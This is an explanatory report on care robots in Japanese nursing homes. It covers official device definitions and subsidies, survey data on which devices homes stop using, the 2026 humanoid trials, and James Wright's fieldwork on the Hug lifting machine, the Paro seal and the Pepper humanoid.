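# What deployed eldercare robots show about specifying and overseeing care

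## What are care robots, and what are they asked to do?

A care robot is a machine that helps a frail person, or the worker who looks after them, by sensing something, deciding on a response and carrying it out. Few care robots look like people. In Japan, which has promoted care robots as national policy since the early 2010s, the term includes motorised walking carts, beds that turn into wheelchairs and sensors under mattresses. Care homes mostly use these plainer devices.

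In slides from about 2017, Japan's health ministry (MHLW) defined a robot as an intelligent mechanical system with three elements: sensors that pick up information, a control system that judges it, and a drive that produces movement. It defined a care robot as care equipment that uses this technology to support a person's independence or lighten a carer's load. The judging can be minimal. For example, the ministry includes sensors that monitor people with dementia, and such a sensor may only compare a reading with a threshold and ring a handset.

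MHLW and the economy ministry, METI, also keep a list of the types of device they want companies to develop and care homes to buy. They drew it up in 2012 and have revised it three times. METI's *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024) announced the latest revision, which replaced "robot technology" in the list's title with "technologies for long-term care" and added exercise training, eating and nutrition, and dementia support. The revised list took effect in April 2025 and has sixteen items in nine areas. It includes both software for keeping care records and machines that lift people, so a Japanese figure for "care technology" may refer to either.

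### The main types of machine

Transfer means moving a person between bed, wheelchair, toilet or bath, and it is hard on carers' backs. Some transfer aids strap onto the carer. Cyberdyne's HAL lumbar suit supports the lower back during a lift. It cost 100,000 yen (about $950) a month to rent, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). Free-standing aids supply some or all of the force. Panasonic's Resyone, then priced at 900,000 yen, is a bed with a section that separates and becomes a wheelchair, so the carer doesn't have to lift the person from one to the other. The ministries exclude ordinary sling hoists, which suspend a person from a frame or rail, from this class.

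The full definitions, in MHLW's *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」を改訂しました* (2024), can be very exact. An outdoor walking aid must push uphill and brake downhill, have at least four wheels, withstand being left in the rain and weigh no more than 30 kilograms, so that a carer can pick it up. Ishinomaki City, in north-eastern Japan, lists a motorised cart by RT.Works as one such aid. The city also lists a flush toilet by TOTO that stands next to the bed, grinds up the waste and pumps it out through a flexible pipe. Other toileting aids estimate when a person will need to go, or help with clothing when they use the toilet. Bathing aids help with washing or with getting in and out of the tub. One is a powered seat that carries the bather over the rim.

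Monitoring devices watch a bed or a room and report to staff. The Neos+Care system uses an infrared sensor to detect movements around the bed that may lead to a fall. According to Kochi Prefecture, the system sends a silhouette image to a carer's handset, and the carer uses it to decide whether to go. It also stores footage from before and after an accident. Simpler sensors lie under the mattress and record sleep. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (2025) counted these sensors among the most practical uses of care technology, because they let staff make fewer night rounds.

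Companion robots comfort, talk with or occupy people. The best known is Paro, a furry robot seal. A Japanese software firm adapted NAO, a small two-legged robot, for care homes. This version has more varied functions than Paro, which METI lists as exercises, yoga for older people, quizzes and one-to-one conversation with a person whose face it recognises.

Like NAO, most deployed care robots run fixed functions and do not learn from the people they serve. Some newer products contain a trained model, but it has a narrow task. *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (서, 2026), a report from a Tokyo trade fair, describes a neck sensor whose AI picks out the sound of swallowing. A specialist then reviews the sound and a video of the meal before changing how or what the person eats. People, not NAO or the neck sensor, hold goals such as "keep this person well", and they express parts of those goals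 when they design a device, buy it or decide when to switch it on.

### How a care home pays for staff and machines

Most care for older people in Japan runs through public long-term care insurance, which began in 2000. Everyone pays premiums from the age of 40. A person who needs help applies for an assessment, which places them in one of seven grades, and the grade determines how much care the insurance will cover. The assessment measures need in estimated minutes of care a day, and the five grades for people who need nursing care range from 32 to 50 minutes at the lowest to more than 110 at the highest. Users pay 10 to 30 per cent of the cost, and the insurance pays the rest.

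The government fixes the price of insured care, so a home cannot charge more even if its staff are patient or it has bought a robot. The only exception is a technology bonus that the government introduced in 2024. A home therefore has to recover the cost of a robot in some other way, usually by saving labour or making staff less likely to leave.

Homes must also meet a minimum staffing level. The basic rule requires one care or nursing worker for every three residents, though some homes with approved technology may now have 0.9 workers for every three. This counts full-time equivalents across all shifts, so the number on duty at any moment is much lower, especially at night. Most homes need more staff than the rule requires. According to MHLW's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), the main type of public nursing home averages one worker for every two residents.

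The whole policy is a response to the difficulty of finding those workers. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022, and the prefectures' estimates add up to a need for 2.72 million in 2040, about 570,000 more. This difference is usually called a shortage, though recruitment could close some of it. But the recruits will have to come from a smaller working-age population. MHLW's figures show the number of people aged 15 to 64 falling from 75 million in 2020 to 62 million in 2040.

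Public money supports both the development and the purchase of care robots. METI began subsidising development in fiscal 2013. Its *ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業（開発補助事業）研究基本計画* (2017) says that companies could not see a market and that users' views rarely reached developers. METI's remedy was to choose device types based on needs in care homes, make firms pass successive reviews of usability and cost, and then help homes buy the devices in volume.

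Purchase subsidies followed, including an early round for about 5,000 homes and other facilities. Under one current scheme, a home can receive up to 1 million yen for each transfer or bathing aid and up to 300,000 yen for most other devices. The subsidy covers at least half of the cost, or at least three-quarters if the home meets certain conditions, such as setting up a committee on safety, quality and staff workload.

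Even so, Vogt and König, in *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, found during research in 2019 that facilities were adopting the devices only reluctantly. AMED, the state agency that funds medical research, attributed this reluctance in its *公募のご案内* (2025) to the high price and to homes being unable to feel or picture the benefit.

The purchase rules in Wakayama Prefecture's *介護テクノロジー導入支援事業実施要綱* set two requirements for a device's purpose: it must fit a definition on the official list, and it must lighten the load on care workers. Residents figure in these requirements only where the definitions mention them. The list describes a market, but it also gives companies that want subsidised customers good reason to build devices that fit its wording.

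### From "help her get up" to a load in kilograms

In an invented example, the care plan of an 88-year-old woman includes the line "help her get up in the morning". This is the objective, meaning what the home, or a machine it uses, is set up to achieve. A good carer reads a great deal into it. She asks how the woman slept, waits if she is dizzy, lets her do what she can still do herself, and on some mornings leaves her in bed.

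The ministries include a version of this goal in their definition of an indoor walking aid. The device must help the user rise from a chair or the edge of a bed, and the user must be able to operate it alone or with one carer. This definition is a specification, which means an objective in written or coded form. It already leaves out two parts of the goal. It assumes that the woman is sitting on the edge of the bed and that she wants to get up, so the carer still has to help her sit up and find out whether she wants to rise.

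Next, a manufacturer needs a specification that an engineer can build to and test, perhaps "raise a load of up to 100 kilograms from a seated position to standing height". This no longer mentions the woman using her own legs. A machine that lifts her full weight meets the specification, but it may also take away the only exercise she gets that morning. Whoever decides which residents use the device, and how much it helps them, has to remember this. In a good home that person is a physiotherapist or an experienced carer, but in a busy home nobody in particular may be responsible for the decision.

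The control software has an even narrower task. It may run the motor while someone holds down a button, and stop it when the machine reaches its full height or the load passes a limit. It takes no account of pain, fright or a slipping foot unless they change the load, so the carer holding the button has to watch for them.

Finally, the manager of the home wants to know whether the purchase was worthwhile. It is hard to measure whether a resident had a good morning, so the manager counts minutes or workers per lift. These measures are proxies, quantities that stand in for what people want. For example, MHLW reports that a transfer aid let one worker do what had taken two, and saved nine minutes of moving and lifting each time staff helped someone use the toilet. That is a real gain for a short-staffed home, but the figure doesn't measure the resident's experience of the aid.

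The specification also leaves out the watching that the second worker may have been doing. Oversight is how people notice that a device is doing harm, or no good, and correct or stop it. Here it comes from whoever is in the room. Two workers can watch the woman's face and feet at the same time, while one who is also operating a machine has less attention to spare. Someone still needs to watch her, even if the lift itself is faultless.

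Specifications can be revised to take more account of the older person. An older version of the official definitions, reproduced in Gifu Prefecture's *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」の定義*, describes a worn transfer aid almost entirely from the carer's side. It must reduce the strain on the lower back, and one carer must be able to put it on and take it off alone. The 2024 version opens with the older person, for whom the transfer must be safe, reassuring and free of strain. This is an improvement, but "reassuring" has no measurable threshold, unlike the requirement that a walking cart weigh less than 30 kilograms. To find out whether a transfer was reassuring, somebody has to ask the resident, or watch closely if the resident can no longer answer.

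### The humanoids on trial in 2026

A humanoid robot with arms and a voice might in principle avoid this narrowing by doing whatever a carer does, but the 2026 trials in Japan were much more modest.

In March the Tokyo company Zeals tested a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, at the University of Tsukuba Hospital. ZEALS (2026) reports that the robot worked in the ground-floor lobby on three evenings, after the outpatient clinics had closed. It walked, avoided traffic cones and pedestrians, guided people by voice to places such as the blood collection room, and carried items. The company reported that it completed every planned task, although the speakers briefly lost power. An empty lobby is an easy setting, however. Caixin's *AI Startup Gives Chinese Robots a Lesson in Japanese Hospitality* (2026) reported that Zeals defines the tasks and designs the actions, so the company's engineers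 still specify what the robot does.

The company's wheeled humanoid, D1, has taken on more daily work. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes a photograph of it carrying dishes on a tray during a trial at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya. According to *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, D1 followed spoken instructions and delivered objects at a Tokyo care facility, but its arm shook when it tried to lift a glass jug, and it repeatedly failed to pour a drink. This account deserves less weight because it is a user-posted item that relays an unnamed report.

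The company Enactic is teaching Ena, a robot still in development, to clean and do laundry because those jobs don't require a trained care worker. At the October trade fair, Ena folded a T-shirt, put it in a bag and closed the zip while an employee steered it by remote control. Remote control is common at this stage. Giulia De Togni, who studies care robots at the University of Edinburgh, observed tests in Japan and wrote in Asia Times in 2026 that people at a distance partly or entirely controlled some of the robots. Engineers had also cleared the floors and stood ready to step in.

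No humanoid in these trials had to lift, wash or feed a resident. In the report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried in 2025, the roboticist Shigeki Sugano said that robots would need to be more precise and intelligent to touch people safely. For now, developers have given their machines chores that support care, where a mistake usually damages only a plate or a shirt.

Since July 2026 the care-home operator Charm Care has been trying out "cinnamon", a humanoid robot by the start-up donut robotics, in one of its homes. The robot was first intended for factory work, according to Tokyo Updates' *A Japanese Robotics Startup Looks Ahead to the Humanoid Age*. The companies' press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), describes the patrol function as complete and help with nurse calls as the next step. A resident would press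 the call button and state a request, and the robot would come and help with it. The software for this is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and worded instructions into movements. The companies say this technology is at an early stage worldwide. An engineer can set out a patrol route in advance, but can't know whether a nurse call will come from someone who wants water, someone who needs the toilet at once, or someone who is frightened and cannot say why.

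## Which robots stay in use, and which are put away?

Japanese care homes were buying simpler machines for years before the humanoids arrived, and the health ministry (MHLW) has tried to count them. Between September and November 2025 it sent a questionnaire to 19,606 care establishments and received 6,875 replies. The results, published in March 2026 in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業*, cover what establishments had acquired and whether they still used it.

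Of the 2,565 residential services in the main sample, 47.2 per cent had monitoring devices. Bathing aids were the next most common at 26.2 per cent, followed by transfer aids at 15.8 per cent. Only 2.9 per cent of services had a companion robot. In fiscal 2022, 30.0 per cent had monitoring devices, according to the ministry's summary of the survey.

The rise in monitoring devices is plausible, because it implies that a little over a third of the homes with sensors got their first one after 2022, and 55 per cent of all owners dated their first purchase to 2021 or later. The rise in software for care records doesn't fit the purchase dates. The summary shows it going from 10.2 to 56.4 per cent over the same three years, but more than half of the owners who gave a date had software before 2021. Either the ministry or the homes must have changed what they counted.

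### Owned but no longer used

MHLW also asked owners of each type of device whether they still used it. The table combines their answers with the price, the share of owners who felt no benefit, and the most common reason for stopping. Only the ownership column is limited to residential services.

| Type of device | Residential services that own it | Owners no longer using it | Median price of one device (yen) | Owners who felt no effect | Commonest reason for stopping |
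|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion robot | 2.9% | 18.8% | 250,000 | 11.5% | Did not have the expected effect |
| Transfer aid | 15.8% | 18.7% | 474,000 | 6.9% | Did not have the expected effect |
| Toileting aid | 2.2% | 12.8% | 330,000 | 7.7% | Did not have the expected effect |
| Walking aid | 4.4% | 11.8% | 500,000 | 2.7% | Intended users no longer there |
| Bathing aid | 26.2% | 2.7% | 2,667,000 | 1.3% | Intended users no longer there |
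| Monitoring device | 47.2% | 1.8% | 150,000 | 1.2% | Intended users no longer there |

Nearly one in five owners of transfer aids and of companion robots had stopped using them, about ten times the rate for monitoring devices. The companion robot rate comes from only 191 owners, 36 of whom had stopped, so the true rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. But the gap between companion robots and monitoring devices is much too large to be due to chance.

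Abandonment means ceasing to use a device that was acquired and still works. The ministry's figures don't quite measure this, because they include owners who never repaired a broken device. They probably understate abandonment in other ways. A home with five devices counts as a user if it still uses one. Of the homes using monitoring devices, 14 per cent had used only some of theirs in the previous week. For transfer and walking aids the share was 22 per cent, though only 126 homes answered those questions. Devices that homes sent back may be missing from the figures. One Japanese home tried three robots and returned them all, and a manager in that position could truthfully tick "not adopted".

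The transfer figures also cover much more than robots. Despite the official definition, the questionnaire let homes count ordinary sling hoists, and 61 per cent of the 903 owners had one. Another 21 per cent had an assist suit, usually without a motor, and only 45 owners reported a powered one. The 18.7 per cent who stopped may therefore have put away hoists, elastic supports or powered machines, and the published figures don't show which type owners were most likely to stop using.

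### What the buyers wanted

MHLW asked owners why they had acquired each device and which of those aims it had served. They could choose several.

Among owners of transfer aids, 94.1 per cent had wanted to reduce the physical and mental burden on staff, and 83.9 per cent felt that the device had done so. Only 46.0 per cent had aimed to improve quality of care, and 33.2 per cent felt an effect on it. The pattern was reversed for companion robots, with 82.7 per cent of buyers aiming to improve quality of care and 67.0 per cent feeling an improvement. According to the ministry's commentary, fewer than a tenth of owners felt no effect, whatever the type of device, but the figure for companion robots in its own table is 11.5 per cent.

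Homes gave up on transfer aids and companion robots at almost the same rate, so buying a device mainly for staff or mainly for residents doesn't make it more likely to stay in use. How far the device fell short of buyers' aims seems to matter more. One measure of this is the gap between the share of buyers who had the device's most popular aim and the share who felt that effect. The gap is 2 percentage points for bathing aids, 8 for monitoring devices, 10 for transfer aids, 14 for toileting aids and 16 for companion robots. Walking aids fit the pattern less well, with a gap of 6 points and a fairly high rate of disuse. The cause could also run the other way, since managers who have put a robot away are unlikely to report that it worked.

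These are managers' impressions. The ministry asked the manager of each establishment to fill in the form, and the manager had often approved the purchase. Only 45 per cent of transfer-aid owners, 51 per cent of companion-robot owners and 57 per cent of monitoring-device owners said they had checked the effects with numbers. The form's example of such a check was a study of working time before and after the purchase, which doesn't measure effects on residents.

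The option "quality of care" was also very broad, covering support for independence, more chances for social contact, and decisions based on evidence. A manager could tick it after starting to use a new sensor's sleep records, or because residents had started singing with a robot. Among the 126 homes that answered detailed questions about transfer and walking aids, 91 per cent agreed that residents could now move more safely, but only 35 per cent agreed that the device had helped residents do things for themselves. All of these homes were still using their devices, so they were probably more satisfied than owners in general.

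### Why another survey gives different numbers

The Care Work Foundation, a Japanese public foundation, runs a separate annual survey. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports the results for October 2025, which cover 8,955 establishments and which the foundation published in July 2026. In residential facilities, 66.7 per cent used bed sensors every day and 9.1 per cent used transfer aids. Across all types of service, only 1.0 per cent used robots that talk with residents.

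In both surveys, sensors are far more common than transfer aids. The foundation's figures should be lower than the ministry's because it counted daily use, while the ministry counted ownership. For transfer aids, this explains most of the difference. If 15.8 per cent of homes own one, 18.7 per cent of those have stopped using it, and about 82 per cent of the rest use it almost every day, then roughly 10.5 per cent of all homes use one almost daily. That is close to the foundation's 9.1 per cent, though the calculation combines figures from several samples.

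It can't explain why more homes apparently use sensors every day than own them. Different definitions are one likely cause. MHLW's form described a monitoring device as a system or platform with sensors and an external communication function. A pressure mat that sets off a buzzer is a bed sensor, but a manager might not think it fits that description.

The ministry and the foundation may also have covered different mixes of homes. The ministry's residential group includes dementia group homes and small local services as well as large nursing homes. Some kind of care technology was in use in 90.5 per cent of the main type of public nursing home, compared with 59.8 per cent of dementia group homes. If the foundation's "residential facilities" were mostly larger homes, that alone would make its sensor figure higher.

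The ministry's 47.2 per cent has a similar weakness, because it is a share of the replies and isn't weighted by the number of homes of each kind. Dementia group homes make up about a quarter of the residential services on the ministry's list but only 7 per cent of the replies. A weighted figure would probably be lower.

Almost two-thirds of the homes the ministry contacted didn't answer. Respondents had to download a spreadsheet, complete it and upload it. This is easier for a home with computers and office staff, so the replies probably overstate the use of technology. A manager with an expensive machine in storage also has little reason to report it.

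Other surveys in the field had lower response rates. Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果* had a response rate of 16.9 per cent. Of the respondents, 18.6 per cent had introduced care robots and another 8.9 per cent had partly done so. 福祉医療機構's *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査結果* (2026), a survey of nursing-home operators by a public welfare lender, had a response rate of 25.3 per cent. The national ranking of devices is fairly reliable because two separate surveys agree on it, but the exact percentages are not.

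### Why devices go out of use

MHLW offered owners seven specific reasons for stopping, plus "other":

- the device did not have the expected effect
- staff refused to use it
- the staff who used it had left
- the intended users were no longer there
- a user or their family refused it
- it had broken and the home had not repaired it
- it needed an update that the home had not carried out

The survey's list of reasons did not include cost, set-up time, storage or the maker's withdrawal of the product, so the survey could not have identified any of these as the main reason, even if one of them was. Other answers in the survey can be used to test some of them indirectly.

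A high price deters buyers but doesn't seem to make owners stop using a device. Among establishments with no care technology, 68 per cent said the purchase cost was a burden. Bathing aids are by far the most expensive devices in the table, but homes almost always keep them, while companion robots, which cost about a tenth as much, often go out of use.

Running costs don't explain this difference either. The median running cost is about 16,000 yen for a companion robot and 90,000 yen for a bathing aid. The ministry's report calls companion robots the most expensive to run, at an average of about 800,000 yen each, but a few extreme answers inflated that average. Age can't explain the difference, since owners had typically bought their first bathing aid around 2016 and their first companion robot around 2021 or 2022.

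**Set-up and storage** fit the pattern better. A sensor under a mattress stays in place and works while the carer does something else, but a carer has to fetch a hoist or put on a suit, often while a resident waits. Of the homes still using transfer or walking aids, 38 per cent complained about finding space for, preparing or maintaining them, compared with 27 per cent of monitoring-device users. Nearly a third said the equipment took too long to put on. MHLW has reported that a transfer aid saved nine minutes on a trip to the toilet, but getting the machine ready could take up all of that time.

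Transfer and walking aids also require more training than monitoring devices. Of the homes using the aids, 84 per cent had held training sessions, twice the share for monitoring devices. Even so, 52 per cent named training and changes to working practices as a problem, compared with 44 per cent for monitoring devices. When homes described the difficulty of getting results from these aids, their most common complaint was that not everyone could attend the sessions. In a home that works in shifts, this means some carers continue to lift by hand because they haven't learned to use the hoist.

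Outright refusal by staff seems to be less common. Of the thirty homes that explained why some of their transfer or walking aids were idle, only five mentioned it. The ministry's figure for monitoring devices, that 99.3 per cent of homes with idle sensors blamed staff refusal, is almost certainly a coding error. Of the 403 homes recorded as giving that answer, 392 left the follow-up question about why staff refused blank.

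**Fit with residents.** Eighteen of the same thirty homes said that the people they had meant to use the device with were no longer there. Residents die, move to hospital or become too frail for a machine that suited them a few months earlier. This especially affects walking aids, because they need someone who can walk with help but not without it, and many residents don't stay in that condition for long. Sensors and bathing aids lose their users too, but the next person in the bed can usually benefit from the same sensor, and everybody in the home needs a bath.

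Subsidies do not seem to explain why transfer and walking aids had a very different rate of disuse from monitoring devices, although many people suspect that homes choose carelessly when somebody else is paying. A subsidy had prompted 44 per cent of the purchases of transfer and walking aids and 40 per cent of the purchases of monitoring devices. Nor did managers impose transfer aids on unwilling staff more often than monitoring devices. Care staff had proposed 49 per cent of the purchases of transfer and walking aids, against 34 per cent for monitoring devices.

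These comparisons are between types of device. They can't show whether a subsidised hoist is more likely to end up in storage than one a home paid for itself, because the ministry asked the question only of homes that still used their devices.

Paying homes for continued use of a device may matter more than helping them buy it. The higher tier of the technology bonus is designed around sensors for every resident, intercoms for staff and software for care records. In the ministry's summary, 62 per cent of homes on the lower tier said that difficulty providing sensors for every resident kept them from claiming the higher tier. A home on the higher tier could lose that income if it switched off its sensors, but not if it put away a companion robot. The payment rule therefore encourages homes to keep monitoring devices in place.

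More than half of the 2,769 owners of monitoring devices came from an extra sample that the ministry drew from establishments claiming this bonus or certain others. The 1.8 per cent rate of disuse may therefore be too low for homes in general, although the true rate would have to be several times higher to match the rate for transfer aids.

A care home may also have to stop using a robot it is happy with because the maker no longer supports it. Robots such as Pepper and NAO depend on spare parts, batteries and software updates. Pepper, a talking humanoid that SoftBank sold to shops, care homes and other customers, went out of production in 2020. Aldebaran, the French company that developed Pepper and NAO, went into liquidation in June 2025, and the Chinese company Maxvision later bought its main assets.

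Makers' withdrawals are unlikely to explain most of the disuse. A home affected by one would probably have ticked "broken" or "needs an update" in MHLW's survey, and neither was the most common reason for any device in the table. Withdrawals matter more for companion robots than for hoists, because a hoist can keep lifting people without a software update.

### What earlier research found

Studies of disabled people who own their equipment had identified similar causes decades earlier. In *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (1993), Phillips and Zhao surveyed 227 disabled adults in the United States and found that they had completely abandoned 29.3 per cent of their devices. They were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it had been easy to obtain, if it performed poorly, or if their needs had changed.

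The overall rates aren't comparable, because Phillips and Zhao counted individual devices while MHLW counted establishments, but the causes are easier to compare. Poor performance in Phillips and Zhao's study corresponds to the missing "expected effect" in Japan, and changed needs correspond to the residents who were no longer there. Phillips and Zhao's finding on easily obtained devices gives some support to the suspicion about subsidies, which the Japanese figures can't confirm or dismiss. They also found that people abandoned devices most often in the first year and after five years. MHLW did not ask when homes had stopped using their robots, so its figures can't separate failed trials from machines that were useful for a time.

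The user's opinion is harder to trace in a care home, because a hoist has two users, the carer who operates it and the resident it lifts. MHLW's form listed possible prompts for a purchase, including proposals from directors, managers and care staff, a maker's sales pitch and a recommendation from another home. It had no option for a request from a resident. The form mentioned residents and their families only later, where it listed their refusal as a possible reason for stopping use.

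## What happened when one care home tried three robots?

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese nursing home and watched what people did with three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, the robot seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. He observed the home's routines before the robots came, while staff tried them out and after the robots had left. His account therefore doesn't depend, as surveys do, on what managers remember and choose to report. He published the work in journal articles and then in a book, *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), whose title is a response to two Japanese books called *Robots Will Save Japan*.

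Wright calls the home Sakura, a pseudonym. It is in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo, and is the most common type of public nursing home. Wright counted 80 residents and 37 care staff, and about half of the staff were permanent. The residents' average age was 89 and their average care grade was 3.9, where 5 is the highest. Almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. The carers were mostly older women, with some men who had lost jobs in manufacturing.

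Each trial lasted six weeks, according to Allison's review *ROBOTS WON'T SAVE JAPAN* (2024). The home borrowed Hug and Pepper, and Wright went to Hug's maker, Fuji, to help arrange the loan. In the health ministry's survey, care staff had proposed about half of the purchases of transfer and walking aids. But at Sakura the manager and a visiting researcher seem to have taken the lead, which may have left carers less patient with the machines' faults.

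### Hug and the work of lifting

Hug is a heavy, boxy machine on wheels with a powered arm. Its software only raises or lowers the arm when a carer presses a button. The goal of protecting carers' backs came from the government's programme for lifting robots and the manager's decision to borrow one, not from the software.

The carers' backs did need protecting. According to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*, staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand, eight times a day for each resident who needed it. Allison's figure of 400 lifts a day must be the total for the home, since it equals eight lifts each for 50 residents. Marshall reports that 86 per cent of the staff complained of back pain, while Allison reports back problems in 58 per cent, perhaps because the two figures measure different things.

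In *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Wright described how staff used Hug. The carer wheeled the machine from storage to the resident, manoeuvred the resident over its arm and pressed a button to raise the arm. The carer then pushed the machine and resident to the toilet, bed or chair, pressed another button to lower the arm, and returned Hug to storage. Staff could not leave the machine in a corridor or bedroom, because a resident might trip over it, bump into its edges or press a button by mistake.

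Hug was also too big for some of the rooms and corridors. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, the robotics researcher Hundt (2024) describes Hug causing traffic jams that stopped the activity around it. One machine could not have handled 400 lifts a day, which is one every three and a half minutes around the clock. If staff had shared it among more residents, they would have spent more of the day pushing it from room to room.

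Only a few residents tried Hug. A couple said it was uncomfortable and others said it was fine. The carers had objected almost as soon as they saw it. They said it looked frightening and residents wouldn't like it, and they took the complaints of discomfort as a reason to stop. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that staff rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one carer said that Hug moved residents around "like a piece of luggage".

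A machine's task in a transfer is to move a body from one place to another. Carers at Sakura also joked and gossiped with residents as they lifted them, and Wright found that this mixture of touch and joking gave both sides *anshin*, or peace of mind. The official definition of a worn transfer aid now requires the transfer to be "reassuring", which is close to what these carers meant by *anshin*, but Hug's arm and buttons added no reassurance. A carer who is holding a resident is also well placed to notice small changes in behaviour, which can be early warnings of illness. With Hug, carers could still talk and watch, but they had to position the resident and steer the machine at the same time.

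Staff also avoided ordinary slings, which are cheaper and involve no robotics, so they didn't reject Hug simply because it was a robot. A smaller or gentler Hug might have met the same resistance. Most of the staff had back pain, and the carers Wright asked blamed lifting for it. The United Kingdom has required employers since 1992 to avoid or reduce manual lifting where it could injure workers, and carers there routinely use hoists. Wright's fieldwork explains well why carers at Sakura refused the machine, but it doesn't establish that residents were safer or more comfortable when lifted by hand. To find that out, the home would have had to compare falls, bruises and pain under both methods, and ask more residents which they preferred.

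### Paro and the resident called Ito

Paro seemed to need much less effort, because a carer could put it on a table in front of residents and get on with something else. It is soft and warm, it learns to respond to a name, and it reacts to touch, speech and light by moving its head, blinking and playing recordings of seal cries. Taipei Times (2018) reported that Paro cost 400,000 yen in Japan and that about 5,000 were in use worldwide, 3,000 of them in Japan. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, had spent more than ten years developing it, with about $20 million in government support. Paro's software produces its reactions whether or not they comfort anyone, so staff had to judge whether they did.

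The trial went well for the first few days. Staff thought Paro was cute and many residents enjoyed stroking it. Then one man found the zip underneath and kept trying to take off the skin, which exposed the mechanical body. The carers thought this was dangerous, so they moved Paro to a table he couldn't reach from his wheelchair.

A woman's attachment to Paro worried them more. At first she talked to it while sitting with the others at her table. Later she took it on her lap, wheeled herself back to her room and put it to bed, and there she talked to it and often cried. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless Paro was beside her. She appears to be the resident whom Wright's book calls Ito, a woman with dementia who was fond of animals.

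The carers disagreed about whether this was good for Ito. Some thought that Paro stimulated her. Others feared that it was making her dementia worse, because she was spending more time alone in her room and speaking less to other people. Paro was supposed to keep residents company while staff were busy, but the carers concluded that residents should have it only for fixed periods under supervision, which gave staff another task. Often they just put it out of reach.

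Wright found reports of similar reactions to Paro among people with advanced dementia elsewhere. In one case, the home had to reorganise its work so that carers could watch more closely. Ito's attachment was therefore probably not peculiar to Sakura, though these reports don't show whether it harmed her.

Hundt argues that the carers and Wright may have judged Paro too harshly. Most people in care homes are disabled, and the disability movement's principle of "Nothing About Us Without Us" means their own view of a machine should count. Hundt thinks the book describes what residents did but rarely looks at the robots from their standpoint. Allison's reading of the book partly supports Hundt. She found that some residents didn't mind the robots or welcomed them, especially Paro, and that the objections came from staff.

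Hundt offers other explanations for Ito's behaviour. Ito may have found Paro calming, as other people with dementia have. The communal room may have been too noisy or bright for her, and Paro may have given her an acceptable excuse to leave. Hundt also points out that many older people in care homes have undiagnosed autism, and that an autistic resident can find relief in an intense interest and time alone. If something like this was true of Ito, taking Paro away and encouraging her to socialise removed a comfort and sent her back to what was distressing her.

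Hundt says that these possibilities may not apply to any particular resident in the book. They fit Ito's wish to be alone better than her crying and refusal of meals, which would worry any carer. But the staff's belief that Paro was driving her into her own world was also an interpretation. Trials of Paro can show whether residents become calmer on average, but not what Ito wanted. To find that out, someone would have had to ask her, as far as her dementia allowed, and compare how she ate, slept and behaved with and without the robot. A quieter room would also have been worth trying.

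Hundt wants strong evidence, including comparisons with alternatives that involve no robot, before a home introduces Paro. Earlier research had found that its cost, the extra work for staff, stigma and the risk of infection limited its use. Hundt and Wright disagree mainly about who gets to say that the robot has failed. At Sakura the carers noticed a problem within days and acted on it, which is how oversight ought to work, but the person most affected seems to have had little say in their response.

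### Pepper and the exercise class

Pepper is about four feet tall, with a touch screen on its chest and a wheeled base. SoftBank marketed it as a robot that could read people's emotions from their faces. Wright says commercial users almost never used this function, because Pepper needed a lot of training on images first. At Sakura its job was to lead recreation sessions, in which it talked to residents, played music and demonstrated upper-body exercises. The routine was fixed in advance. A software company had developed one such routine from the exercises of a Japanese recreation expert.

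The manager was very keen to have Pepper sing the national anthem or local songs to impress residents and staff, but the trial model didn't let users choose songs. Comparing Pepper with Kabochan, a talking doll shaped like a little boy, he said the doll made good sales material but was "not a real robot". He seems to have borrowed Pepper partly to show that Sakura was a modern home, which a robot could do even if nobody exercised.

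To hold a session, staff gathered the residents in a large room, wheeled Pepper to the front, started it and tried to get it online. The home barely had the Wi-Fi Pepper needed, and the robot sometimes broke down. Staff then explained what Pepper was, which they had to do every day, presumably because many residents did not remember it from the day before.

Residents were interested in Pepper, but they mostly didn't do the exercises. Those at the back could not see the short robot properly or make out its high-pitched voice. To help them follow, a carer stood beside Pepper, copied its movements and repeated its words. The session therefore needed at least as many staff as before. The carers still enjoyed having Pepper around, which made it more popular than Hug.

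An instruction to "demonstrate arm exercises" covers only the part of the class that residents can see. A carer who leads a class alone can slow down for someone who is struggling, tease someone who isn't trying, or drop an exercise that nobody likes. Pepper kept to its programme, so the carer beside it had to do the same. Wright saw this as the clearest example of a skilled job becoming a manual one.

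Residents elsewhere gave Pepper better reviews. In 2018, the World Economic Forum reported that 84-year-old Kazuko Yamada, after an exercise session with Pepper, told a reporter that such robots were wonderful and could be conversation partners for people who live alone. Her praise is consistent with Wright, whose residents were also interested, because residents can enjoy a robot and still need a person to get them moving.

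Sakura adopted none of the three robots because its manager decided that none had saved enough labour. In 2018, 85 per cent of Japanese businesses with Pepper leases also did not renew them, according to a figure from Wright's book that his podcast interviewer quoted.

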